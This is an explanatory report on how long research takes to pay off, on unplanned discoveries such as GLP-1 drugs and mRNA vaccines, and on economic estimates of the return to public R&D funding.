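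Some of the benefits would have been very hard to predict in a grant application. An Australian project on animal models of heart disease helped persuade an institute to build a facility for genetically modified animals, which led to a business worth millions of dollars. A Canadian project on the coronary arteries of salmon contributed to evidence that farmed salmon are a safe source of omega-3 fats.

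### How long the benefits took

Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that had measured lags in health research and found that they rarely measured the same thing. In the table below, the medical and drug lags and the general estimate for commercial products come from their review. The last row comes from an analysis of eight molecular techniques, such as DNA sequencing and CRISPR gene editing, which its author described in The Conversation. Economists also estimate lags from productivity statistics, without tracing particular discoveries.

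| What the study followed | The clock starts at | The clock stops at | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed basic research in weapons (Hindsight) | A new idea and its first test | Use in a weapon's design | 9 years (median) |
| Undirected basic research in weapons (Hindsight) | A new idea and its first test | Use in a weapon's design | 20 years or more for some events |
| Non-mission research behind five innovations (TRACES) | Each research event | Introduction of the innovation | More than 20 years for 70% of events, more than 30 for 30% |
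| Commercial products, including drugs | Academic research | Sale | 7 years |
| US drugs | Making the chemical | Official approval | 11.5 years |
| Drug discoveries told as histories | The science that made the drug possible | Sale | 28 years on average, from 11 to 67 |
| Heart research used in UK guidelines | Publication | Clinical guideline | 13 years, from 9 to 14 |
| Care of newborn babies | Oldest paper in a chain of four generations of citations | Newest paper in the chain | 17 years, from 13 to 21 |
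| Various treatments | Original research | Use by doctors | 17 years |
| Heavily cited medical treatments | First description | First heavily cited study | 24 years (median); half took 14 to 44 |
| Eight molecular techniques | Basic biological research | Practical payoff | About 25 years on average |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of start and end points. The lag for US drugs starts when chemists make the molecule, by which time most of the underlying biology may be decades old. The shortest lag, 7 years, ends when a product goes on sale, and the 13-year lag for heart research excludes the time between receiving funding and publishing the results.

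The two 17-year figures in the table agree partly by coincidence, since they cover different parts of the process. Balas and Boren got theirs by adding up average delays from separate studies of different stages. One of those studies had given a range of 6 to 13 years for its stage. Morris and colleagues calculated that allowing for that range changes Balas and Boren's 17 years to between 17 and 23.

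COVID-19 vaccines show how much the measured lag between research and its benefits depends on the starting point. Early in the pandemic, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examined whether getting from research to a vaccine in use could take 17 months instead of 17 years. Regulators authorised the first messenger RNA vaccines in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Counted from the 1990 experiment showing that mouse muscle makes proteins from injected messenger RNA, the lag was 30 years.

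A forecaster who assumes the wrong lag between research and its benefits can badly misjudge the research's value. Morris and colleagues describe an estimate of the return on British heart research through better health. The return was 9% a year with an assumed lag of 17 years, but the same health benefits would have given 13% with a lag of 10 years and 6% with a lag of 25.

### What successes alone cannot show

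Except for Retrosight, these studies looked only at research that had led to an innovation. They can therefore estimate what share of the research behind innovations was basic, but not how often basic research succeeds. Suppose a council had funded 1,000 basic projects and 100 applied ones, and someone traced the resulting products to 70 of the basic projects and 30 of the applied ones. Basic projects would make up 70% of the useful research, even though only 7% of them were useful, compared with 30% of the applied projects.

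The Hindsight report makes this mistake when it suggests that a budget for mathematics and physical science might be about a tenth of the budget for weapons technology, because 9% of the events were scientific and each cost slightly more than a technological event. To judge whether that was wise, the department would have needed to know how many of the scientific projects it funded had produced nothing useful. The same objection applies to using the 70% from TRACES to argue for more basic research.

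Hindsight's staff knew that they had studied only successes, and explained that failure is hard to define in research. They gave the example of the Navaho missile, which never entered service, but whose guidance systems and rocket engines became the basis for later missiles and submarines. An evaluator would have called the programme a failure or a success depending on the date and on which products they looked at.

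Knowing how a story ended also makes the path look more obvious than it was, an error called *hindsight bias*. Suppose a drug depended on five steps, and at each step scientists could choose among four equally sensible directions. Someone tracing the drug's history finds one chain of five events, each leading naturally to the next, but scientists at the start would have faced 1,024 possible chains. The history leaves out the other 1,023 because nothing came of them or because nobody tried them.

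Hindsight itself found signs that the people involved had not foreseen where the research would lead. In a sample of important scientific contributions, the scientists' colleagues had known about the work but disagreed sharply about its merit. The successful scientists left the group and found money elsewhere. In at least four cases the idea became a dominant technology, and the report concludes that these technologies would probably not exist if officials had required a cost-effectiveness test beforehand. This is a good argument for having several funders, though it doesn't show how many scientists left their groups to pursue ideas that failed.

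Even short-range forecasts went wrong. In at least three projects, including the Lance missile, the department began development after receiving assurances that the necessary science and technology already existed. But about 41% of the events behind Lance came after development had started. Engineers had extrapolated from experience and been too optimistic. They were forecasting a few years ahead about a machine they were already designing, which is far easier than predicting what a study of bacteria will yield in 20 years.

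A traced lag measures how long a success took but, like a traced percentage, it doesn't measure how likely success was. The 25-year average for molecular techniques is therefore not a forecast for the council's own bacteria grant, even though the CRISPR technique grew out of research on how bacteria resist viruses. All eight techniques are linked to Nobel Prizes, won or expected, while an ordinary project will most likely never lead to such a technique.

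Estimating the odds that research will pay off requires choosing studies before anyone knows the outcome, then following all of them. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did this in 2003 with 101 papers from leading journals that reported highly promising basic research. Only 25% had led to a clinical trial after 20 years, according to *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, and a trial is still some way from a treatment. Because the sample was small, the true rate for such research could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 34%.

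The papers in this sample were not typical, since leading journals had already accepted them and their findings had clear medical potential. The bacteria grant has no findings yet, and if its first paper appears in 2030, only 16 years will remain before the ministry's 2046 deadline. The council should therefore put the chance of a clinical trial by then well below one in four.

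## Unplanned discoveries and unexpected uses

No applicant would have forecast the benefits of the salmon study in Project Retrosight. People often cite cases like this as a reason to fund research without asking what it is for, but a forecaster needs to know how common they are.

### Three kinds of surprise

Scientists may find something they were not looking for, or find what they were looking for by an unexpected route. A long-known result may also turn out to have a use that nobody had in mind.

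Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, compiled 118 examples of lucky discoveries using the papers of the sociologist Robert Merton, who had collected such stories from the 1940s onwards. Yaqub classified each example by whether the scientist was working on a defined problem and which problem the discovery solved.

| Type | Defined problem? | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | In 1943, investigators checking whether an enemy had gassed some soldiers found that mustard gas lowered white blood cell counts, which led to chemotherapy |
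| Mertonian | Yes | The same problem, by an unexpected route | In 1948, John Cade tested a lithium salt of uric acid against mania, and it worked because of the lithium |
| Bushian | No | A problem that already existed | In 1879, Constantin Fahlberg was studying sugar chemistry when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands, which came from saccharin |
| Stephanian | No | A problem that came up later | In 1903, Édouard Benedictus dropped a coated flask that cracked without scattering, and later used the idea for car windscreens |

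The names refer to Horace Walpole (who coined the word "serendipity" in 1754), Merton, Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan. Yaqub admits that the boundaries are blurred. Fahlberg, for instance, was free to direct his own research, but a sugar importer was paying for it.

When a surprise is Mertonian, a forecast that the scientists would reach their goal was right, even if it was wrong about how. With the other three types, the payoff would not have been on any list of the project's expected uses.

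### A lizard's venom and the GLP-1 drugs

In the early 1980s, researchers found that the venom of the Gila monster, a North American lizard, acts on cells of the pancreas. John Eng, a doctor in New York who was searching for unknown hormones, reported in 1992 that the venom contained a new one, exendin-4. It resembles GLP-1, a human gut hormone that prompts the pancreas to release insulin when blood sugar is high. The body destroys GLP-1 within minutes, but exendin-4 lasts for hours. US regulators approved a synthetic copy as a diabetes treatment in 2005.

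In 1980, a careful forecaster could have said that venom research had a small chance of leading to a drug. Chemists had already developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, from work on a viper's venom. Nobody could have predicted a use in diabetes, because scientists had not yet identified GLP-1. In 1992, the forecaster could have said that the research might lead to a diabetes drug, but that most candidates fail. By 2005, it was reasonable to expect more drugs of this kind and to mention obesity, since experiments in 1996 had shown that GLP-1 made rats eat less. Forecasting the size of the later market for weight-loss drugs would have been much harder.

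Gerard (2026), introducing a lecture in *Matt Clancy on Science and the Returns to R&D*, oversimplifies the origin of Ozempic as "Gila monster spit → ozempic → weight loss". Semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, is a modified form of the human hormone GLP-1, which companies were already studying in the 1990s. The venom showed that a long-lasting version could work, but companies might have reached semaglutide without it. In that case, the payoff of the venom research is perhaps a few years' head start, which is worth a lot but much less than the whole market for these drugs.

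### Superconductors beyond the expected limit

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only when very cold. The highest known temperature for superconductivity rose from 4 kelvin (K), or 4 degrees above absolute zero, in 1911 to 23 K in 1973, then stayed there for 13 years. According to Sornette and Zajdenweber, even renowned scientists thought a breakthrough was very unlikely. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, of IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found a ceramic that superconducts at 33 K. They had been looking for better superconductors among metal oxides, although most of these are insulators. Other laboratories tried related compounds, passed 90 K within a year or so and eventually reached 135 K.

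A forecaster in 1985 who extrapolated the trend would have expected the record superconducting temperature to reach about 29 K by 1993. A careful one might have added that all the best materials so far were metals and alloys, that the record could jump if someone found a different family, and that the chance of this happening within 20 years was 5%. This would have been a good forecast, even though the record had jumped by 1987 and would have made it look like a mistake.

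After high-temperature superconductors were discovered in 1986, it was easy to predict further temperature records but hard to predict their practical value. Many people expected cheap superconducting power lines, because the new materials work in liquid nitrogen, a much cheaper coolant than liquid helium. But these ceramics are brittle and hard to make into wire, and 40 years later their uses are still specialised, such as the magnets that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building for its fusion machine.

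Sornette and Zajdenweber conclude that continuing to fund an apparent dead end can be worthwhile, because the cost is limited and the possible gain is large. One success cannot show that this is a good policy. A funder that kept 20 such lines of research open for ten years, at £100,000 a year each, would spend £20 million and would need to know how many eventually succeed.

### Messenger RNA before the pandemic

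Messenger RNA carries the instructions that cells use to make proteins. After a 1990 experiment in mice, a forecaster could have written that doctors might one day use messenger RNA to make patients' cells produce drugs or vaccines, but probably not within 20 years, because the molecule breaks down quickly and the immune system attacked it.

Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, kept working on messenger RNA. Willis, in *Making Our Own Luck*, includes her among the future prizewinners who struggled to win early funding, and the university demoted her in 1995. Ten years later, she and Drew Weissman, an immunologist who wanted to make an HIV vaccine, showed that altering one of RNA's building blocks largely prevents it from triggering an immune reaction. Both messenger RNA vaccines that regulators authorised in December 2020 used such a change, and the two scientists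 won a Nobel Prize in 2023.

By 2005, a careful forecaster would have said that one large obstacle was gone and that there was a fair chance of a vaccine or treatment for some disease by 2025. The forecaster could not have named COVID-19, which did not yet exist, but the SARS outbreak of 2003 was a good reason to expect another new virus. The use in a vaccine was therefore unsurprising, although the particular disease and the speed of development were surprising.

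The panels that turned Karikó down may have been well calibrated. If each of 100 similar proposals had a 2% chance of success, a panel would be right to say that any one would probably fail. But if it rejected all 100, it would lose about two successes, which could be worth more than all 100 grants would cost.

### What the famous cases leave out

These three cases are famous because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often research proves unexpectedly useful. Histories traced back from products have the same limitation. The stories may also be inaccurate. Merton thought that many of those he collected were exaggerated, understated or legendary, and he could not confirm most of the ones he tried to check.

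Much valuable research was also aimed at a known need. Bednorz and Müller wanted better superconductors, and Weissman wanted a vaccine. Planning and chance often alternate. *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* sorts drug discoveries into four patterns: pure chance, chance followed by planning, planning followed by chance, and planning throughout. In the 1950s, doctors found that imipramine, which had failed as a treatment for schizophrenia, relieved depression. Research into how it worked then helped companies design newer antidepressants such as fluoxetine (Prozac).

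Targeted research also produces unexpected discoveries. Louis Pasteur helped found bacteriology while working for the French wine industry, and Bell Labs engineers who were trying to remove static from telephone calls helped start radio astronomy. Yaqub therefore argues that serendipity does not necessarily strengthen the case for basic research or weaken the case for targeted research.

The best reply to the charge of picking winners is to count surprises across large sets of ordinary papers and grants.

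### Papers that find readers late

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, scored more than 22 million papers from over a century, every one of which had at least one citation. Their *beauty coefficient* measures how late and how suddenly a paper's citations arrive. It draws a straight line from the paper's citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year, and adds up how far the paper falls below that line:

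*B* = sum, for each year up to the best one, of (line − citations) / (citations, or 1 if there were none)

Suppose a paper has no citations for 19 years after publication and then 20 in year 20. The line rises by one citation a year, so *B* is 1 + 2 + … + 19 = 190. If the 20 citations had come in year 10, *B* would be 90. If the paper had received two citations every year before year 20, *B* would be only about 86, because other scientists had been using it all along.

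The scores run continuously from low to very high, and no gap separates sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. About one paper in 100 scored 33 or more, and one in 22,000 scored 318 or more. A paper can pass 33 with nine uncited years followed by eight citations, but passing 318 takes something like 29 uncited years followed by 22 citations.

How common sleeping beauties are therefore depends on the cutoff chosen. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that the coefficient does not set one, so users must choose their own. The same data can fit both Ke and colleagues' description of the phenomenon as "not exceptional" and the description of delayed recognition as "more or less rare" in *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016).

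Citations to the 15 highest-scoring papers took between 46 and 101 years to take off, with a median of 67. One of these papers, published in 1958, describes a way to make graphite oxide. It attracted little attention until 2007, three years after physicists isolated graphene and chemists began looking for ways to make it in bulk. A ministry that reviewed the citations to any of the 15 after 20 years would have seen nothing unusual.

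About 80% of the top 1,000 papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from other fields. This is a problem for forecasting by peer review, because reviewers usually come from the applicant's own field and are unlikely to know what another field will need in 40 years.

These figures probably overstate how late the recognition came, since scientists now publish far more papers than they did in 1950 and so make far more citations. Citations in papers are also a poor guide to delayed practical use. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated the coefficient for about 850,000 papers twice, once from citations in papers and once from citations in patents. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.09, so the papers that scientists rediscover late are mostly not the ones that inventors rediscover late.

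### Patents outside the funded disease

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) found in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* that about half of the patents from extra NIH money fall outside the targeted disease. The NIH may put more money into areas that are already promising, so simply comparing well-funded areas with poorly funded ones would not show what the money achieved. They used a quirk of the NIH's rules to get round this problem.

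1. Each NIH institute covers a disease or part of the body, and each review panel covers a branch of science. A research area is one combination of the two, such as cancer and cell signalling.
2. Close to an institute's payline, the worst score that still wins a grant, an application's rank is largely luck. If an area has ten applications there, about five should win.
3. If seven win, the area has a *windfall* of two grants, or about $3.2 million at the average grant size.
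4. Areas with windfalls should differ from the others only by chance, so any extra patents that follow are an effect of the money.

As a check, they confirmed that an area's windfall in one year did not predict its funding in the years before or after.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to an estimated 2.7 more patents by private firms, or about one for every two or three grants, with a 95% range from about zero to more than five. A simpler comparison of the same research areas, which did not rely on windfall funding, gave 3.6 patents and a narrower range. The count includes related patents that do not cite NIH research, so it allows for the possibility that public money displaces firms' own research.

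When Azoulay and colleagues separated the patents by disease, the same $10 million produced 1.4 patents in the area that the NIH had funded and 2.2 in other areas, so 61% fell outside the target. (They estimated the two figures separately, so the sum differs from the overall estimate of 2.7.) The simpler comparison puts the share outside the target at 46%. "About half" is a fair summary, but many of these patents would not have surprised anyone. The National Cancer Institute, for example, might fund a study of cell division in frog embryos knowing that it also bears on ageing and wound healing.

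Unlike the famous cases, the record of NIH grants includes the failures. Even 20 years after the award, fewer than 5% of grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug.

### Comparing stated aims with results

Newer studies compare a grant's intended subject with the papers it supported. Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, used 90,962 NIH grants from 2008 to 2016 and about 1.25 million pairings of a grant with a resulting paper. The NIH labels each grant with categories such as diseases and types of research. The researchers trained a program on these labels, used it to label the papers, and called a paper's category unexpected if its grant did not have it.

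| Measure | All categories | After merging similar categories |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one unexpected category | 70% | 58% |
| Average share of a paper's categories that were unexpected | 40% | 33% |
| Papers with only unexpected categories | 13% | 11% |

Removing the program's likely labelling errors lowered the 70% only to 66%. Both sides of the funding debate can cite these results, since the 70% favours leaving scientists alone and the 87% of papers that were at least partly on target favours targeted funding.

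Grants that answered an NIH call for research on a chosen subject were about 4 percentage points more likely than others to produce a paper with an unexpected category. Grants aimed at a disease produced slightly fewer unexpected categories than other grants. Both differences are small, so the NIH's attempts to steer research seem to have had little effect on how often it led to unexpected subjects.

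Coburn, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-disease spillover from research funding*, found a similar pattern for grants aimed at four diseases. Most of the 337,573 grant-paper pairs linked a grant for one disease to a paper on another. The studies of patents, aims and diseases share some authors, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks.

Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may have expected some of the results the study counts as "unexpected" because a paper's labels differ from its grant's. For example, if a diabetes grant leads to a paper on diabetes and kidney disease, the program counts a surprise, but a kidney doctor would not. The study also left out grants that produced no papers, so it measures how often published work strays from the grant's aim, not how often a grant leads to something useful.

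### Can a forecaster predict the rate?

Popper argued that nobody can know a discovery before making it. His argument rules out listing future surprises, but not predicting how many there will be. Suppose a medical research council expects 100 patents from its grants and, following Azoulay and colleagues, gives each a one-in-two chance of falling outside the field it funded. If the patents are independent, the council can expect 40 to 60 outside the field. For a single grant for research on bacteria, it can say only that any resulting patent may well have nothing to do with antibacterial drugs.

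The same reasoning applies to sleeping beauties. According to *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), the probability that a deeply neglected paper will awaken falls as a power law with the length of its sleep. If a council's grants produce 10,000 papers that behave like those Ke and colleagues studied, about 100 will eventually score 33 or more, and there is about a 36% chance that at least one will score 318 or more. Most of the awakenings may come after the ministry's deadline.

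A base rate of surprise has to come from a similar funder that sorts its research in a similar way. The NIH has 27 institutes and more than 200 categories for labelling grants, and a funder with only five broad fields would record far fewer surprises from identical research. The rate can also change with scientists' working conditions, as Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues showed in *Serendipity in Science* (2023). From 1979 to 1989, university libraries in North America adopted new cataloguing rules that moved some journals to different shelves. The *Journal of the American Medical Association*, for example, moved from A to J, so readers looking for it passed unfamiliar titles. Afterwards, scientists with more open reading habits cited newer and less familiar work and published more innovative papers than less open colleagues. Scientists with deep experience of one subject relied more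 on what they already knew.

Willis, a former NIH official, claims that major breakthroughs in biomedicine occur at a steady rate. Willis's team divided about 18 million papers into some 50,000 topics and studied 21 topics that had led to major prizes. A burst of new and quickly influential papers had preceded each discovery by an average of five years. The team then looked for the same pattern in other topics and found it in four or five each year, a number that seems to have stayed constant for two decades. Of the 18 topics it flagged from 1994 to 1997, it traced 17 to a breakthrough.

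This steadiness is suspicious, because if breakthroughs were independent events averaging 4.5 a year, the odds against getting four or five in each of 20 years would be several hundred million to one. The method may be picking out a roughly fixed number of leading topics each year. Not every flagged topic was a surprise, since one of the 17 successes was the sequencing of the human genome, which its planners had announced in 1988. Like DELPHI, the method also needs published papers, so it cannot help a council judge a new proposal.

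Even if the number of unplanned discoveries were steady, their total payoff would not be, because the value of discoveries is heavy-tailed and one can be worth more than all the rest combined. A research council could still use the usual share of unplanned results to correct a forecast that counts only intended uses. If half the patents from its funded research usually fall outside the target area, it can roughly double the number it expects from the target alone, but it has no comparable rule for estimating their value.

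Willis proposes an experiment to test whether funders could use the signals. It would randomly assign half of the roughly 30 topics flagged from 2018 to 2023 to receive strong support for ten years, at about $300 million a year in total, and compare them with the other half. But if 17 out of 18 such topics lead to a breakthrough without special support, extra money can hardly raise that rate. At most, the experiment could show that the money made breakthroughs come sooner.

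## Economic estimates of the average return to research

Nobody can predict the value of each unplanned discovery, so economists estimating the return to research usually compare its cost with the gains to an industry or a whole country, however those gains arose. Some track the costs and benefits of particular innovations. Others compare a country's growth with its research spending, or examine how productivity changed after a government changed its research budget.

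Economists report the average return to research either as a benefit-cost ratio or as a yearly rate of return. The yearly rate, called the internal rate of return, is the discount rate at which the benefits are worth what the research cost. If a research council spends £1 million now and the benefit is £4 million in year 10, the yearly return is 14.9%. If the £4 million comes in year 20, the return is only 7.2%. At a discount rate of 3%, the benefit-cost ratio would fall much less, from 3.0 to 2.2. Two studies can therefore agree on the ratio and report very different yearly returns, or the reverse.

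### Particular innovations

The economist Zvi Griliches published the best-known early estimate in 1958. He studied hybrid corn, which gives higher yields than older varieties. The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up several decades of spending on research into hybrid corn.
2. Estimate how much extra corn farmers grew because of it, and subtract the cost of the extra inputs they used.
3. Convert all the costs and benefits to their value at a single date. Griliches used a rate of 10% a year.

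Jones and Summers summarise Griliches's result as $7 of benefit for every dollar of research, or a yearly return of at least 35 to 40%. Griliches considered this estimate conservative. Later researchers applied similar methods to mainframe computers, medical scanners and many farm technologies. Across 37 industrial innovations in two studies, the median yearly return was 71%.

The corn study, like the histories traced back from products, covers only successful research. If a funder had also paid for six failed projects of the same cost, the seven together would only have broken even. But case studies leave out the discoveries with the widest uses, such as electricity and the laser, because nobody can list all their benefits. Jones and Summers conclude that it is unclear whether the cases overstate or understate the typical return.

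In 1991 Edwin Mansfield estimated the return to academic research, which is closer to fundamental research than R&D as a whole. He surveyed 76 large US firms, which reported that about 11% of their new products and 9% of their new processes would have been impossible or substantially delayed without academic research from the previous 15 years. The lag between the research and commercial introduction averaged about seven years. Mansfield compared the gains from these innovations with spending on academic research and estimated a return of 28% a year, which he called very tentative.

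His method has an advantage over the corn study because it counts unsuccessful academic research as a cost. But it depends heavily on firms' judgement of what they could have done without the universities. Its 15-year limit, like Hindsight's short window, also leaves out older research, and so probably much fundamental research.

### A country's growth against its research spending

Jones and Summers avoided choosing cases by treating the whole US economy as a single case. They imagined that the country stops all research for one year and then does the same projects it would have done anyway.

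1. The country saves one year's research spending. As a share of output this is *x*/*y*, which has averaged about 2.7% in the US.
2. Productivity does not grow during that year. Every later discovery comes a year late, so output in every later year is lower by one year's growth, *g*, about 1.8%.
3. At a discount rate *r*, losing *g* every year for ever has a present value of *g*/*r*.
4. The benefit-cost ratio is therefore

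(*g* / *r*) / (*x* / *y*)

With a discount rate of 5%, the ratio is (0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027, or 13.3. In an economy with an output of £100, the pause would save £2.70 of research spending but reduce output by £1.80 a year for ever, a loss worth £36 today. Economic growth makes the later losses larger than £1.80, but it also increases the later research spending that the pause postpones, and the two effects cancel out. The yearly return is the value of *r* that makes the ratio equal to 1, which is *g* divided by *x*/*y*, or 67%.

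This method solves two problems that case studies cannot, because it counts the cost of every failed project and the benefits that spill over between firms and industries. If one firm merely takes customers from another, national output does not rise, so the method does not count the firm's new sales as a gain.

It also rests on a strong assumption in step 2, that output per person would not grow at all without research. Jones and Summers tested this and other choices one at a time.

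| Assumption changed | Benefit per $1 | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | $13.3 | 67% |
| Discount rate of 7% instead of 5% | $9.5 | 67% |
| Benefits start after 6.5 years | $9.6 | 20% |
| Benefits start after 10 years | $8.1 | 16% |
| New machines and buildings count as part of the cost | $4.0 | 20% |
| Official figures overstate inflation by 1.1 points a year, so true growth is higher | $21.5 | 107% |
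| Longer lives count as a benefit (cautious version) | $15.8 | 79% |

Jones and Summers say it is difficult to get the average below $4 even with very conservative assumptions, but combining two of the corrections can bring it lower. They suggest a sceptic could assume that half of all productivity growth needs no investment, because workers simply get better at their jobs. If the cost also includes all new machines and buildings, the average falls to about $2, which is still a good return but far below $13.

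The 6.5-year delay is an average over different kinds of research. Jones and Summers assumed that product development, which makes up 63% of US research and development spending, takes three years to pay off. They assumed six years for applied research (20% of spending) and 20 years for basic research (17%). The 20-year figure comes from a 1990 study by James Adams, who compared academic research with later productivity growth in the industries that could use it. The lag is shorter in patent data, averaging six years between a scientific paper and a patent application that builds on it directly, but much basic research reaches patents only through other research. If all research took 20 years to pay off, the ratio would be 4.9 and the yearly return 11%.

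The formula gives misleading results for a country that benefits from research done elsewhere. A country that spent only 0.5% of its output on research and grew by 1.8% a year would have a ratio of 72, because the formula attributes all its growth to its own small research budget. A similar problem probably affects Jones and Summers's figure for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its members spent less on research than the US and grew faster, so the ratio is 31.8. The UK finance ministry therefore could not find the return on British research by putting the country's growth and research spending into the formula.

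### Fundamental research and the next pound

The ministry wants to know about fundamental research, but the 13.3 is an average for all research and development. If the true average is 5, basic research, at 17% of spending, could return 10 while the rest returns 4, or nothing while the rest returns 6. The national totals would be the same in both cases. Jones and Summers note that basic research, applied research and product development probably have different returns and leave the differences to future work.

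The ministry also has to decide whether to spend more or less, and for this it needs the *marginal return*, the return on the next pound. An average can be high because a few early projects were excellent, while an extra pound would go to poor ones. To estimate the difference, Jones and Summers used a standard model in which new ideas depend on two numbers. One, *σ*, says how much more the country discovers when it does more research at the same time. If *σ* is 1, doubling the research doubles the discoveries, and if it is 0.23, doubling the research adds only 17%. The other, *θ*, says how much existing knowledge helps or hinders new discoveries. In this model

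marginal return = average return × *σ* / (1 + (*σ* − *θ*) × *g*/*r*)

*θ* and *σ* are linked because together they must reproduce actual US growth. If *θ* is 0, *σ* must be 0.9 and the marginal return is $9.0 per dollar. If *θ* is 0.75, *σ* must be 0.23 and the marginal return is $3.7. Jones and Summers say the evidence does not settle the value of *θ*, so the model gives a range of returns. Throughout that range the next dollar returns more than a dollar, but this depends on the baseline of 13.3. With a baseline of 2, the lowest marginal return would be about $0.6, a loss.

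Another approach is to estimate what a country would lose by cutting the projects that reviewers liked least. A 2025 study of a 40% smaller NIH, by Clancy and his colleagues, linked many drugs to such projects but did not put a value on the links. If reviewers could rank grants by payoff, a small cut would lose less per dollar than a large one, because the weakest grants would go first. The US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, made a rough check by scaling up the effect of small changes in NIH funding from the patent study by Azoulay and colleagues. The resulting losses were in the same range as those in the 40% study. This is weak evidence that the marginal return at the NIH is not far below the average, and it fits the finding that review scores predict results poorly.

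### What happened when Congress changed the budget

Simply comparing research budgets with later growth can mislead, because governments may spend more on research when the economy is doing badly or when a promising technology has already appeared. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2026), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, looked for changes in US research funding that had other causes.

1. They collected the funding that Congress approved from 1947 to 2019 for five agencies that account for about 90% of federal research spending: the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the NIH and the National Science Foundation.
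2. They picked out the 257 large changes, meaning rises of at least 5% or falls of at least 2.5% after inflation.
3. They read budgets, presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why each change happened. They set aside 46 that were responses to the state of the economy, such as the extra NIH money in the 2009 stimulus.
4. They kept the changes made for other reasons, such as the creation of NASA after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and President Nixon's "war on cancer".
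5. They estimated how productivity differed after these changes, quarter by quarter, for up to 15 years. To remove growth that was already likely, they allowed for past productivity, past research and the share prices of high-technology, manufacturing and health companies.

They used the date the new funding took effect instead of the date agencies spent it, because firms and universities can anticipate the spending. The sorting in step 3 mattered little. Using all the changes gave almost the same results, so the business cycle was probably not the main threat to the comparison.

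Business-sector productivity did not change clearly for several years after an increase in non-defence research funding, then rose slowly. When the increase raised the government's stock of research capital by 1%, productivity was about 0.2% higher after 15 years. Research capital is accumulated research spending, minus an allowance for knowledge going out of date. Other measures changed in a plausible order, with the number of researchers rising after three to eight years, valuable patents rising after about seven, and new science and engineering doctorates peaking after about ten.

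Some of the gain may have come by an indirect route, since state and local governments also built more schools, universities and roads after these increases. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtracted an estimate of what this construction added. They concluded that a 1% rise in non-defence research capital alone raises productivity by about 0.06%. A simple version of their calculation then turns this into a return:

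return = effect of a 1% rise / research capital as a share of output = 0.06 / 0.039 = 1.54

Each dollar of non-defence research capital adds about $1.54 to output every year for as long as the capital lasts, a yearly return of 154%. "The Returns to Government R&D: Evidence from U.S. Appropriations Shocks" estimates returns of 140% to 210%, depending on the method. It also estimates that government-funded research accounts for one fifth of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War.

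A return of 154% is not directly comparable with Jones and Summers's 67%, because Jones and Summers assume that the gain lasts for ever, whereas research capital wears out. Statisticians usually assume that it loses 16% of its value a year. At a discount rate of 5%, an annual gain of $1.54 that shrinks by 16% a year is worth about $7.3 today, even if it starts at once, which is about half of Jones and Summers's $13.3.

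The range of 140% to 210% is probably less certain than it looks. An earlier draft of *The Returns to Government R&D* put the return at 150% to 300%. Much of the evidence also comes from NASA, whose budget rose and fell sharply around the Moon landings. Without NASA, the central estimate stays about the same, but by the simple calculation above the 95% range widens from roughly 115% to 190% to roughly 100% to 260%. When Fieldhouse and Mertens also estimated defence research separately, the range without NASA became so wide that it included large losses.

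The same method shows no lasting productivity gain from defence research within 15 years. The reason may be secrecy, the larger share of defence money that goes to product development, or benefits that take longer to arrive. In any case, the return depends on the kind of research a government funds. At the peak of the non-defence spending increases, at most 32 cents of each added dollar went to basic research and 20 cents to applied research, so the non-defence estimate is not an estimate for fundamental research alone.

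In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) used their results to forecast that the increases in research funding authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 would raise US productivity by 0.2 to 0.4% after seven years or more, if Congress provided all the money. Congress is not obliged to provide the money it has authorised.

### Benefits in other countries

These figures cover only US gains. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, applied the same approach to 69 other economies from 1980 to 2019. When Congress increased research funding by an amount equal to 1% of the federal stock of research capital, productivity in those economies was about 1% higher 12 years later. Non-defence research produced most of the gain, which was largest outside the OECD. De Souza and colleagues think poorer countries gained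 from open scientific publications, from importing machines that contained the new technology, and from skipping older technologies.

De Souza and colleagues estimate, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the worldwide return on US non-defence research is about twice the domestic return. If that is roughly right, a ministry that counts only domestic benefits should halve the worldwide return. The domestic share may well be lower for a country smaller than the US, because more of the firms that could use a discovery are abroad. Such a country also benefits from research funded elsewhere, whether or not it funds any itself.

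### From an estimate to a budget forecast

Legislators need a forecast for a specific amount of money in specific years. *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Congressional Budget Office makes one, using the example of an extra $30 billion a year for non-defence research from 2027 to 2036. That would raise current US spending on such research by about a third.

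One of the office's two methods treats research as a stock of capital, like roads:

1. Work out when agencies will spend the money. About three-quarters goes out within two years, and the rest can take up to seven.
2. Add the spending to the stock of research capital, which then loses 7% of its value each year.
3. Let the effect on productivity build up over 15 years after the spending, then fade over the next 15. The size of the effect comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens.
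4. Put the result into the office's model of the whole economy, which adds effects on investment, wages and interest rates.

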